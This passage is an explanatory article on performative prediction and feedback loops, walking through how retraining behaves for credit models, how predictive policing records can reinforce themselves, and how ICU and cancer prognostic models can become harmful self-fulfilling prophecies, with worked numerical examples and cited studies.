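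After each deployment, the applicants change three of those facts: the share of their available credit that they use, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. Each applicant weighs the benefit of a lower forecast against a cost that grows with the square of the change. The best choice for each fact is

new value = old value − ε × the model's weight on that fact

where ε is large if changes are cheap. If the weight is 0.5 and ε is 2, applicants lower that fact by one standard deviation. Their repayment does not change, so the simulation covers gaming but leaves out the effect of interest rates.

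Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small but never settled when ε was too large. In a version with only two facts, both of which borrowers could game, retraining ended close to the optimal model with a small ε and swung back and forth with a large one. The theoretical condition for convergence was stricter than necessary for a variant of retraining that takes one small step per round. That variant also converged for small values of ε, although none of the values tested met the condition.

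The simulation probably understates the effects of gaming because all the applicants change each fact by the same amount. The model in use therefore still ranks them in the same order, and only the level of its forecasts falls. Real applicants differ in what they know about the model and in what they are able to change, so a model could end up favoring the best informed.

The 2020 theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not bowl-shaped in the weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) proves a version that covers them. It assumes that the data respond to the forecasts and not to the weights, which is more realistic, since applicants rarely know the weights. The paper also reruns the credit simulation with a small network and a different kind of gaming, in which a rejected applicant replaces the facts he can change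 with those of another applicant chosen at random.

Retraining converged in the settings where they had proved it would. They think the stable network relies less on facts that applicants can change, because those facts keep varying while repayment stays the same. If so, retraining can make a model harder to game. But their guarantee for neural networks holds in this simulation only if every applicant, however low the forecast risk, faces at least a 67 percent chance of rejection. Few lenders work like that, and this minimum keeps the feedback weak by limiting how much the forecast can affect the decision.

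In February 2026, Kehrenberg and colleagues wrote that they knew of no study that had measured a distribution map from real deployments. Most experiments in the field take a real dataset and add an invented response to the model's predictions. To measure the map, a bank would have to deploy many models on real applicants and wait for the results, which would be expensive and possibly unethical. The interest-rate loop also remains an illustration in this literature. Perdomo and colleagues describe it but do not estimate how much a higher forecast of default risk raises the default rate at any real bank.

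### Convergence to the worst model

Retraining can also converge and still do harm. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which it leads to the worst model available. The case is abstract, but it could describe a bank that forecasts demand for a new kind of loan and hires staff to match. Let θ be the forecast, and therefore also the staffing level, between 0 and 1. If z is the demand that follows, the bank's profit is

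profit = θz − θ²/2

For any fixed demand, the most profitable staffing level is z itself. But customers cannot take out loans that nobody has time to process, so demand depends on staffing:

z = 0.75θ

At full staffing, demand is 0.75 and profit is 0.25. An analyst who assumes demand will stay at that level calculates that cutting the staff to 0.75 would raise profit to 0.28. When the bank makes the cut, demand falls to 0.56 and profit to 0.14. The analyst refits the model and recommends a staff of 0.56, which lowers profit to 0.08. Each new version looks like an improvement when judged on the latest data, but it lowers the bank's profit. The process ends with no staff and no profit, the worst result any staffing level could give.

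This example meets all the conditions of the convergence theorem. Smoothness and strong convexity both equal 1 and sensitivity is 0.75, so the ratio is 0.75. On this problem, retraining leads to the worst model whenever the ratio is between one half and 1. Perdomo and colleagues had proved a limit on how far apart stable and optimal models can be, which seemed to make stability a reasonable substitute for optimality. Here that limit is 1.5, but the range of possible models is only 1 wide.

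Miller and colleagues also give an example of a purely self-fulfilling prediction, in which the average outcome equals whatever the model forecasts. Every model is then stable, so retraining never changes the model, although models with lower forecasts have smaller errors.

Their remedy, like Lucas's, is to estimate how people respond instead of refitting the model. The bank deploys a series of models with randomly varied weights, records how the applicants' data shift with the weights, and fits a straight line to the relationship. It can then calculate what data any candidate model would produce and pick the best one before deploying it.

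In the credit simulator, this method needed a few thousand samples, while a general trial-and-error search for the optimal model had not fully converged after a million. When Miller and colleagues made the feedback a million times stronger, their method lost only a little accuracy, while two versions of retraining soon stopped improving. The test favors their method because the simulated applicants respond in exactly the straight-line way it assumes. A real bank would also have to explain to its customers why it had used randomly altered models to price their loans.

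### Feedback stronger than the signal

The convergence theorem covers only feedback that is weak enough. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when a model's influence on the outcome is larger than everything else. In the simplest version of his model,

average outcome = stable signal + b × forecast

The *stable signal* is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, and b is the feedback strength. Suppose the bank forecasts its dollar loss on each loan, and it would lose $100 on one borrower's loan if it forecast no loss.

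Analysts often add a penalty that pulls forecasts toward zero. They minimize the squared error plus the penalty times the square of the forecast, and the best forecast is then the average outcome divided by 1 + penalty. Each round of retraining therefore gives

next forecast = (stable signal + b × current forecast) ÷ (1 + penalty)

Starting from a forecast of $100, four cases run as follows.

| b | Penalty | First four forecasts ($) | Forecast settles at | Actual loss at that point |
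|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 100, 150, 175, 188 | $200 | $200 |
| −0.5 | none | 100, 50, 75, 63 | $67 | $67 |
| 1.2 | none | 100, 220, 364, 537 | never | grows without limit |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 100, 147, 184, 214 | $333 | $500 |

With b = 0.5, the prediction is self-fulfilling, and the forecast ends up calibrated at double the loss the bank would have had if it had forecast none. With b = −0.5, the prediction is self-defeating, perhaps because the bank offers help to borrowers it worries about, and the forecasts alternate above and below their final value before they settle. With b = 1.2, each extra dollar of forecast loss causes $1.20 of actual loss, so the forecasts grow without limit as the bank retrains. A penalty of 0.5 prevents this, because each round then multiplies the distance to the final forecast by 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8. In general, retraining converges if b, ignoring its sign,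 is smaller than 1 + penalty, so a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the feedback is.

Analysts normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise in a small sample, and Hardt's result gives them a second purpose. But the penalized forecast is too low, since the bank expects to lose $333 on a borrower who actually costs it $500. The bank could multiply the forecast by 1.5 to get the right figure for its accounts, as long as it kept setting interest rates from the lower number. If it set rates from the $500 figure instead, the loss would rise to $700.

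Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives, here the borrowers, but not the absolute numbers. A borrower with a stable signal of $200 would end up with a forecast of $667, twice that of the borrower with a signal of $100. The ranking is enough for a platform that only needs to decide which video to show first. For such uses, he also proves that an organization can rescale its forecasts to a fixed overall size after each round instead of using a penalty, and that the ranking will then approach the right one under positive feedback of any strength. A lender needs the numbers too, because it has to set interest rates and hold enough money in reserve.

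Hardt gives the example of a platform on which 90 percent of what drives a click is the model's own display ranking and 10 percent is the quality of the item. With repeated retraining, the model's scores eventually converge on quality, but each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 22 rounds to remove nine tenths of the original error. That would take about three weeks for a platform that retrains every night, but 66 years for a lender that waits three years for repayments before each round.

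The bank may not have to wait, because it can calculate b after two rounds of retraining. In the first row of the table, the forecast rose by $50 and then by $25. The stable signal is the same in both rounds, so it drops out of these changes, and their ratio gives b = 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5. The signal is then 150 − 0.5 × 100 = $100, and the bank can go straight to the stable forecast of 100 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = $200. If there is a penalty, the bank multiplies the ratio by 1 + penalty to get b. The method works even when each round changes the forecast by more than the last. The first three forecasts in the third row give 144 ÷ 120 = 1.2, so the bank would know after two rounds that it needs a penalty.

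This calculation assumes exact averages. With a finite number of loans, it works best while the forecasts are still changing a lot. Near the stable model, successive versions differ so little that chance variation can make the ratio unreliable.

Differences between borrowers cause a more serious problem, because they can make even the ranking wrong. Suppose Ann has a stable signal of $100 and b = 0.5, perhaps because she has no savings to cover a higher interest rate. Bob has a signal of $120 and b = 0.2. Without a penalty, Ann's forecast settles at $200 and Bob's at $150, so the bank ranks Ann as the worse risk, although Bob would cost it more if it forecast no loss for either of them. The bank can still estimate b separately for each type of borrower, provided it has enough of each. A penalty of 2 would also correct the ranking, with forecasts of $40 for Ann and $43 for Bob. Their actual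 losses would be $120 and $129, lower than without the penalty, because in a self-fulfilling setting lower forecasts cause smaller losses.

The two-round calculation is unreliable when conditions change between rounds. Suppose b is 0.5 throughout, but a recession raises the stable signal from $100 to $130 between the first and second rounds. The forecasts are then $100, $150 and $205, and the ratio is 55 ÷ 50 = 1.1. The bank would conclude that its model was causing runaway losses, when the recession had caused the jump. A rival bank that retrains on the same applicants could cause the same error. Retraining is less vulnerable to change than this calculation. As long as the absolute value of b stays safely below 1 + penalty, the influence of the starting model fades, and if conditions repeat in a regular cycle, the forecasts settle into a cycle too.

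All these results are proofs about averages over a whole population, and they require every kind of applicant to keep appearing in the data. Lending violates this requirement because a bank sees repayments only from applicants it accepts. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on accepted applicants can push the model in the wrong direction and undermine the guarantee that retraining reaches a stable model. A bank that underestimates a group's risk and lends to it will soon see the defaults, but one that overestimates the risk and stops lending gets no repayment data to correct its mistake.

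## Police patrols sent where earlier patrols recorded crime

Police on patrol find crime only where they go, just as a bank learns about repayment only from the people it lends to. Both are cases of *selective observation*, in which a model's predictions determine which outcomes an organization records. In policing, this can create a loop in which a model directs patrols to a district, the patrols record crimes there, and the next version of the model, trained on those records, directs more patrols to the same district.

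Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime and all crime records come from patrols. A model forecasts that 90 percent of the crime will be in district A, so the force sends 90 percent of its patrols there, and about 90 percent of the recorded crimes then come from A. The forecast looks accurate, but a forecast of 10 percent would have looked just as accurate. Higher interest rates can cause real defaults, but this forecast changes only where crime is recorded, not how much occurs in each district.

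Crime records can reflect where police patrol even when no model directs them. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) reports that after New York City's police began to pursue minor offenses in the 1990s, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. The housing police went from making none of these arrests to making 3,769, while the transit police went from 499 in 1995 to 57 in 2003. The police had changed where they looked, since it is hard to believe that marijuana smokers had moved from the subway to public housing on that scale.

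### Drawing balls from an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduce the loop to one officer, two districts and an urn. It works as follows:

1. The urn holds a red ball for every incident on record in district A and a black ball for every incident in district B.
2. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. The officer goes to A if it is red and to B if it is black.
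3. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gets one more ball of that color.

The chance of finding a crime on a visit equals the district's true crime rate. This assumption favors the police because it rules out officers looking harder in one district than in the other.

If the two rates are equal, the share of patrols going to A eventually settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and the luck of the early draws. With one ball of each color at the start, every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one of the districts ends up with more than 90 percent of the patrols. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the share usually settles within ten points of 60 percent. Any split of patrols produces new records in the same proportions, so an imbalance in the old records tends to be permanent.

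If the rates differ at all, the proof gives a harsher result: the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, and the urn starts with 100 balls of each color. Patrols in proportion to crime would give B 11 out of every 21, or 52.4 percent. Leaving chance aside, the urn develops like this:

| Patrols so far | Balls for A | Balls for B | B's share of patrols |
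|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 155 | 51% |
| 3,300 | 259 | 285 | 52.4% |
| 134,000 | 5,767 | 8,650 | 60% |
| 2.9 million | 102,400 | 204,800 | 67% |

The share reaches the correct value and keeps rising. Each patrol in B records slightly more crime, and B also gets more patrols, so the difference between the districts enters the records twice.

The table also shows how slowly this can happen. At one patrol a day, B would need more than 360 years to reach 60 percent, and in any real city, chance would matter more than the drift for a long time. The drift slows because each new ball makes up a smaller part of a growing urn. It does not slow in this way when software discards old records, so the split can become extreme much sooner. Larger differences in crime also speed up the drift.

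### Crimes that residents report

Police records also include crimes that residents report, and a burglary victim can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, and both match the true crime rate, a district's average new records per day are

new records = ½ × crime rate × (1 + share of patrols)

The 1 represents the reports, which come in every day, and the share of patrols represents the discoveries. Patrols no longer all end up in one district. With rates of 10 and 11 percent, B's share of patrols settles at 53.6 percent, close to the correct 52.4 percent. With rates of 10 and 20 percent, it settles at 73 percent, when 67 percent would be correct. Ensign and colleagues point out that the error is small when the rates are close, but a force then has little use for forecasts because it would divide its patrols almost evenly anyway.

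Residents' reports are also an unreliable measure of crime. Isaac cites a study of US victim surveys from 1973 to 2005 in which victims had reported only 40 percent of nonlethal violent incidents and 32 percent of property crimes to the police. Policing can affect reporting. Another study estimated that after officers in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude, minority neighborhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls than they otherwise would have. A model that measured crime by calls would have counted the drop in calls as a fall in crime.

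### Discounting what patrols were likely to find

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction. When the officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball from the urn and records the incident only if that ball is the other color. The more often patrols visit a district, the more of its incidents this rule discards.

Suppose A gets 90 percent of the patrols, and the crime rates are again 10 and 11 percent. In 1,000 days the officer visits A 900 times and finds 90 crimes, and visits B 100 times and finds 11. The rule keeps a tenth of the incidents from A, or 9, and nine tenths of those from B, or 9.9. The ratio of 9 to 9.9 is the same as 10 to 11, so the new records reflect the true crime rates despite the uneven patrols. Over time, adding these records moves the patrols back toward the correct split.

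A force could also keep every incident but give less weight to those recorded where patrols were more likely, as survey statisticians do with people who were more likely to be sampled. Either way, only the data that go into the software change, so a force can use these methods with software it buys from a company. The discount applies only to crimes that officers discover, because reports from residents do not depend on patrols.

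The correction works only if every district keeps some chance of a patrol. Ensign and colleagues choose each day's district at random in their model, but they say real forces send officers to the areas with the highest forecasts. An area whose forecast is never high enough gets no patrols, so it produces no discoveries to weight. A force would need to send some patrols at random for the correction to work. The proof also depends on discoveries and reports tracking true crime, and Ensign and colleagues warn that their solution may fail where this doesn't hold.

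### The Oakland simulation

The urn model built on a simulation that Kristian Lum and William Isaac published in 2016. They used the published algorithm of PredPol, a company whose software forecast where crimes would occur from the type, place and time of past ones. The algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes that can have aftershocks. The forecast for each small area is

expected crimes = background rate + a boost for each past crime, fading with time

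Lum and Isaac studied drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California, in 2010 and 2011. Drug crime suited the study because a national health survey asks people about drug use regardless of whether they have had contact with police. They combined the survey with a synthetic population of Oakland to estimate how many drug users lived in each 150-meter square. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but recorded drug crimes were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were nonwhite and had low incomes.

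The algorithm reproduced the pattern in the police records. According to Isaac, it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and other groups at about 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly even across races. To test the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed a 20 percent chance each day that police would discover additional crimes in a targeted square. The algorithm assigned a higher and higher probability to crime being concentrated in the squares it had already picked.

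Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, that it used crime reports instead of arrests, and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where she and Isaac worked. She wrote that the Oakland data included incidents without an arrest, and that about 65 percent were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. She added that the loop would appear even if the estimates of drug use were wrong, because it depends only on police finding more crime where the algorithm sends them. That is true of the simulation, but the extra discoveries were an assumption, so the study could not measure how many more crimes real patrols would have recorded.

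Ensign and colleagues used the same data to test their correction. Oakland's busiest area had 609 recorded drug incidents and a randomly chosen area had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the busiest area. An urn model that started from these records and discarded 1 percent of its balls each day eventually sent every patrol to the busiest area, when the correct share for that area was 61 percent. With the correction, the share came close to 61 percent. They also ran the PredPol algorithm for 300 simulated years. Its patrol shares varied wildly between runs. The correction brought them to around the correct value, but they remained noisy.

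### The Los Angeles trial

The best field evidence on PredPol's method comes from three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with twenty boxes, 500 feet on a side, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm or a police analyst, and officers did not know which. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Victims usually report these crimes, so any feedback loop would have been weaker than in the urn model that relies only on crimes police discover.

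At average patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 percent with the analysts', but the difference between the two could have been due to chance. If patrols do prevent crime, the forecast is partly self-defeating, an effect the urn model leaves out. Fewer victims call from the patrolled boxes, so later forecasts send patrols elsewhere.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared the arrests on the two kinds of days. Across whole divisions, they found no significant difference in the number of arrests or in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. Inside the boxes, arrests were much more common with the algorithm's maps:

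| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per crime, analysts | Arrests per crime, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3% | 10.7% |

The algorithm's boxes also contained two to three times as many recorded crimes, so arrests per crime were no higher. Brantingham and colleagues conclude that the algorithm did not bias arrests. But the racial comparison inside the boxes is weak because it includes only 20 arrests of white people with the analysts' maps and 32 with the algorithm's. Arrests per crime could also hide an effect of extra patrols if officers found some of the recorded crimes themselves, because arrests and recorded crimes would rise together.

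The trial had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to an arrest. It also could not show whether the usual pattern of arrests was already biased, because it compared two ways of choosing boxes. It could not reveal a feedback loop like the one in the urn model either. Such a loop builds up over months as records accumulate, but the trial switched between maps from day to day, and both kinds of days added to the same city records. To detect the loop, a police department would have to have some divisions use the algorithm for a long time while others did not, and measure crime in both groups without relying on patrols.

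Brantingham and Mohler had helped write the first report on the trial. According to Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, developers of the software were among that report's authors. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to forecasts built from reported property crimes. They write that pessimism may be warranted if a force uses data on arrests or on offenses that officers can choose whether to pursue.

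### Chicago's list of people

Selective observation can also affect forecasts about individuals. In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department began piloting its Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people thought to be at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The first version estimated a person's risk of being killed by counting links to homicide victims. Someone arrested with a person who was later murdered had a first-degree link, and someone arrested with one of the victim's associates had a second-degree link.

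The list was meant to prevent shootings, but commanders got little guidance on how to use it. Most told their officers to make contact with the people on it. In more than two thirds of the management presentations that Saunders and colleagues observed, nobody mentioned the list.

Because the department refused to choose people for the list at random, Saunders and colleagues compared the listed people with 17,754 others who had links to homicide victims. They weighted this comparison group to resemble the listed people in age, race, arrests and risk score. Its average risk score was still lower, 209 against 269, so they also adjusted for the difference statistically. Over the next year, listed people were no more or less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group. Police recorded more contacts with them, and they were an estimated 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

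That last figure rests on nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group. Saunders and colleagues found little sign that the list had provoked shootings. Police gave them another explanation, that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, the list led to more arrests of the people on it without changing how many people they shot. Someone judging the forecasts by these arrests would think the list had picked out dangerous people, even if officers had only been more likely to investigate them. The explanation is plausible but unproven. The date of the shooting was on record for only five of the nine arrests, and four of those shootings came after the list.

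The list did little to serve its original purpose. Only 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on it. Homicides fell by about four a month when the list began, but Saunders and colleagues found drops at least as large when they analyzed the data as if it had begun in one of the six preceding months.

Later versions made it easier for the loop to occur. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that they scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, 399,412 people by July 2018. The scores were based partly on arrests for violence and weapons, whether or not those arrests led to a conviction. A shooting victim who had never been arrested got no score. Extra police attention could raise a person's score by leading to more arrests, although Saunders and colleagues had found no significant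 rise in arrests overall. The loop also depends on updating the scores, which the department did not do between August 2016 and January 2019. During that time, officers used scores that did not reflect new arrests, including any that the scores had caused.

### What became of these systems

Chicago ended its program in November 2019. The inspector general had found that the scores were unreliable, the training was poor and access to the scores was too loose. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles dropped PredPol in the spring of 2020 after years of criticism over racial bias and civil liberties. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland did so in January 2021. Researchers had not measured a feedback loop in any of these cities. The Markup (2021), a news outlet, noted that few independent studies of such software existed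 because the companies had not released their raw data.

Unlike the Oakland simulation, The Markup's investigation that year used PredPol's actual forecasts. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, reports that the software disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods and largely avoided white ones. But earlier patrols, differences in how often residents call the police, or real differences in crime could produce the same pattern, and the forecasts alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

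Police continue to use predictive systems. In Britain, SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI* lists forecasting crime hotspots and allocating resources among the uses that forces have tried or adopted. The civil liberties group Liberty is campaigning for independent testing of any such system before use and continuous monitoring afterwards. The Home Office's *The predictors of police demand* (July 2026) reviewed the evidence on what predicts demand for the police in England and Wales. Demand can be easier to forecast than crime because a force needs enough staff to answer calls whether or not those calls reflect crime accurately.

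The news site 404 Media reported in September 2026 that U.S. Border Patrol units analyze people's financial activity and other data to find drivers who may be worth searching. According to Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, the units pass their leads to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Officers can find contraband only in the cars they search, so if the units judge their methods by how often these searches succeed, they will learn nothing about the drivers they did not pick unless they compare the results with searches of drivers chosen another way.

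## Hospital models whose forecasts decide who is treated

Doctors use forecasts to give cholesterol-lowering drugs to the people most likely to have a heart attack, but when a treatment is scarce or hard on the body, they may reserve it for the people most likely to survive. A hospital usually learns what happened to all its patients, unlike a police force, which learns little about districts it does not patrol. But the hospital never learns how a patient would have fared under a different treatment, and the forecast may have determined which treatment the patient got.

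Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe two hypothetical cases, one for each use. In the first, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9 percent chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors withhold ECMO and he dies. The hospital withholds it from similar patients for five years, so fewer of them survive, and a model retrained on those years predicts a 0 percent chance. ECMO may have improved enough by then to save some of them, but the hospital cannot learn this from its records because none of these patients received it.

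The cutoff makes sense only if patients with the worst forecasts gain the least from treatment. That may be true of someone with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a heart transplant. But a stem-cell patient could gain a lot from ECMO and still face a high risk of death.

The second hypothetical model forecasts whether a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will have a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. When the forecast risk is high, doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, which often prevent the fall. Anyone who then compares the forecasts with the outcomes will conclude that the model exaggerates the risk. More effective treatment makes the model look less accurate, so the hospital may switch off an alarm that was saving lives.

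Retraining can also undo the benefit, as it did for the bank that assigned financial advisers. If early treatment cuts the rate of dangerous falls in a high-risk group from 40 to 10 percent, a retrained model forecasts 10 percent, doctors stop treating the group early, and the rate returns to 40 percent.

### When a higher AUC means worse care

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a hospital can be misled in this way. Their main example is a cancer center that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because of its side effects. The center builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumor, and keeps radiotherapy for the patients with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose the treatment.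 But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiation.

The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use forecasts this way. For instance, they use the Manchester score to avoid overtreating people with small-cell lung cancer who have a poor outlook.

To see what happens to the AUC, suppose the center has 100 patients with each kind of tumor (the numbers here are invented). Of the patients with fast-growing tumors, 50 percent survive six months with radiotherapy and 30 percent without it. Of those with slow-growing tumors, 70 percent survive six months either way.

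| Who gets radiotherapy | Fast-tumor survival | Slow-tumor survival | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 70% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Slow-tumor patients only | 30% | 70% | 50% | 0.70 |

When everyone gets radiotherapy, the 120 survivors and 80 deaths make 9,600 pairs. The survivor has the better forecast in 3,500 of them and the same forecast in 4,600. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (3,500 + 2,300) ÷ 9,600, or about 0.60. Under the new policy, 100 patients survive and 100 die, which makes 10,000 pairs. The survivor has the better forecast in 4,900 of them and the same forecast in 4,200, so the model's ranking improves to an AUC of 0.70 even though 20 more patients die.

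Suppose the cutoff for treatment is a 60 percent chance of survival. If the center retrains, the new model will forecast 30 percent for fast-tumor patients. The retrained model is performatively stable because that forecast is correct under the new policy, and doctors will keep withholding the treatment that would raise these patients' chance of survival to 50 percent.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *harmful* if some group of patients does worse after the hospital starts using it. They call it *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises, which is a narrower test than whether the forecast made its own outcome more likely. Their main theorem says that some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. It assumes that:

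1. The model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient, such as whether the tumor grows fast.
2. Before the hospital had the model, it treated everyone or no one.
3. It now treats only the patients whose forecast is above a cutoff, which means one of the two groups.
4. The mix of patients stays the same.

They also show when this is bound to happen. If the treatment harms neither group and doctors give it to the patients with the best outlook, the AUC cannot fall. This holds however accurate the model was on old records. It also holds whether the hospital used to treat everyone, so that one group lost treatment when the model was introduced, or used to treat no one, so that the other group gained it.

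Treatment changes for only one group, so any change in the AUC comes from that group. The AUC rises if the gap between the groups widens and falls if it narrows. Someone who knows the earlier practice can therefore tell whether patients gained or lost:

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
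| Patients with the best outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The tumor model belongs in the first row and the sepsis alarm in the last. Suppose the alarm covers 100 high-risk patients, of whom 40 percent would have a dangerous fall in blood pressure without early treatment, and 100 low-risk patients, of whom 10 percent would. Treating the high-risk group lowers its rate to 10 percent too. The number of patients whose blood pressure falls dangerously drops from 50 to 20, but the alarm's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

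van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated the change in AUC for many combinations of treatment effects. Harmful models with a rising AUC appeared without any extreme effect, and in some of them the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They also appeared where the treatment helped one group and hurt the other, a case in which the theorem cannot say for certain what the AUC will do.

The table is less useful in a hospital that used to treat some patients of each kind, as most did. If the cancer center had irradiated half of each group and then switched to slow-tumor patients only, treatment would have changed for both groups. If radiation helped everyone, the slow-tumor patients would do better, the fast-tumor patients would do worse, and the AUC would rise. Total survival could rise or fall, depending on which group responds more. The AUC would also change if the mix of patients changed or a second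 model affected the same patients' treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for reviewing models that hospitals adopted without a proper test.

### Models that stay calibrated

Their second theorem is that if a model is calibrated on the old records and still calibrated after doctors start acting on it, then it has changed no outcomes. Calibration means that the forecast for a group equals the share of the group who have the outcome. The forecast is the same before and after deployment, so the share must be the same too. Either doctors treat the group as they did before, or the change in treatment made no difference to the outcome.

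When a model is calibrated, its average forecast equals the overall rate of the outcome. If the model stays calibrated and the mix of patients doesn't change, the average forecast stays the same, and so must the overall rate. This holds beyond the simple setting, however many facts the model uses and whomever the hospital treated before. A calibrated model that lowers a hospital's death rate must therefore lose its calibration, unless the mix of patients changes or someone retrains the model.

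With more than two kinds of patients, though, individual outcomes can change while the model stays calibrated. Suppose 100 people share a forecast of 40 percent, and the new treatment lowers the risk to 20 percent for half of them and raises it to 60 percent for the rest. Forty people still have the outcome, so the forecast still matches the overall rate, but half the group is worse off. A hospital also has a limited number of patients, so a small real effect can be hard to distinguish from chance.

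van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model which stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions. This goes too far when the treatment has costs of its own. The cancer center could have stopped irradiating the slow-tumor patients, who live no longer for it. Survival would have stayed at 50 and 70 percent and the model would have stayed calibrated, while half the patients escaped the side effects. That was the center's aim in the first place.

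A calibration check would have flagged the tumor model, which forecast 50 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumors when only 30 percent survived. The sepsis alarm would have failed the same check because its patients did better than forecast. An auditor therefore has to look at whether patients did better or worse than the model predicted. Even then, the auditor is comparing outcomes before and after deployment, and other changes at the hospital could explain the difference.

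A calibrated model also does not show whether a treatment works. *2-Step Agent* (2026) constructs two sets of past records that lead to the same perfectly calibrated model, although the treatment helps in one and harms in the other. In a hospital version of this example, patients in both sets score one point better on a health scale than they would have with the standard dose of a drug. In the first set, doctors gave one unit more than the standard dose of a drug that adds a point per unit. In the second, they gave one unit less than the standard dose of a drug that takes away a point per unit. A decision maker who sees only the forecasts can choose the wrong treatment, but one who also learns the average past dose can work out whether the drug helps or harms.

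### Life support after cardiac arrest

The best evidence from real hospitals concerns forecasts that doctors make themselves. Many patients stay in a coma after their hearts are restarted, and most of those who die do so after doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* includes 69 patients whose life support was withdrawn for this reason, of whom 68 died in the hospital. The number of deaths would probably have been similar even if some of the forecasts had been wrong.

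In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many of these patients might have recovered. Their registry covered 2,391 comatose patients treated at one center between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 woke up and left the hospital alive, and 340 were brain-dead or left without regaining consciousness. The other 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. They included the deaths from organ failure and repeated arrest because doctors who expected a bad outcome might have held back treatment from those patients too.

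Small groups drawn from 38 international experts reviewed each of the 1,431 cases, including brain scans and recordings of brain activity. Each expert separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left the hospital alive if life support had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert thought so | All experts thought so |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% of cases | 15.9% of cases |
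| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

Elmer and colleagues lead with the 63.8 percent figure, but a case counts toward it if a single expert saw a 1 percent chance. The stricter figures suggest that the forecast was right for most of these patients and can no longer be checked for a minority. The estimates are also opinions. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. They had also learned to read the warning signs in a field where doctors often withdraw life support when those signs appear. Experts from the treating hospital gave lower estimates than the others.

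The timing of withdrawals is also a concern. Guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours before making a forecast. A quarter of the withdrawals for a poor neurological outlook came within 37 hours of the arrest, while half of the patients who recovered took more than 47 hours to wake. The patients whose life support was withdrawn early may have been plainly worse off, but their records are not enough to tell.

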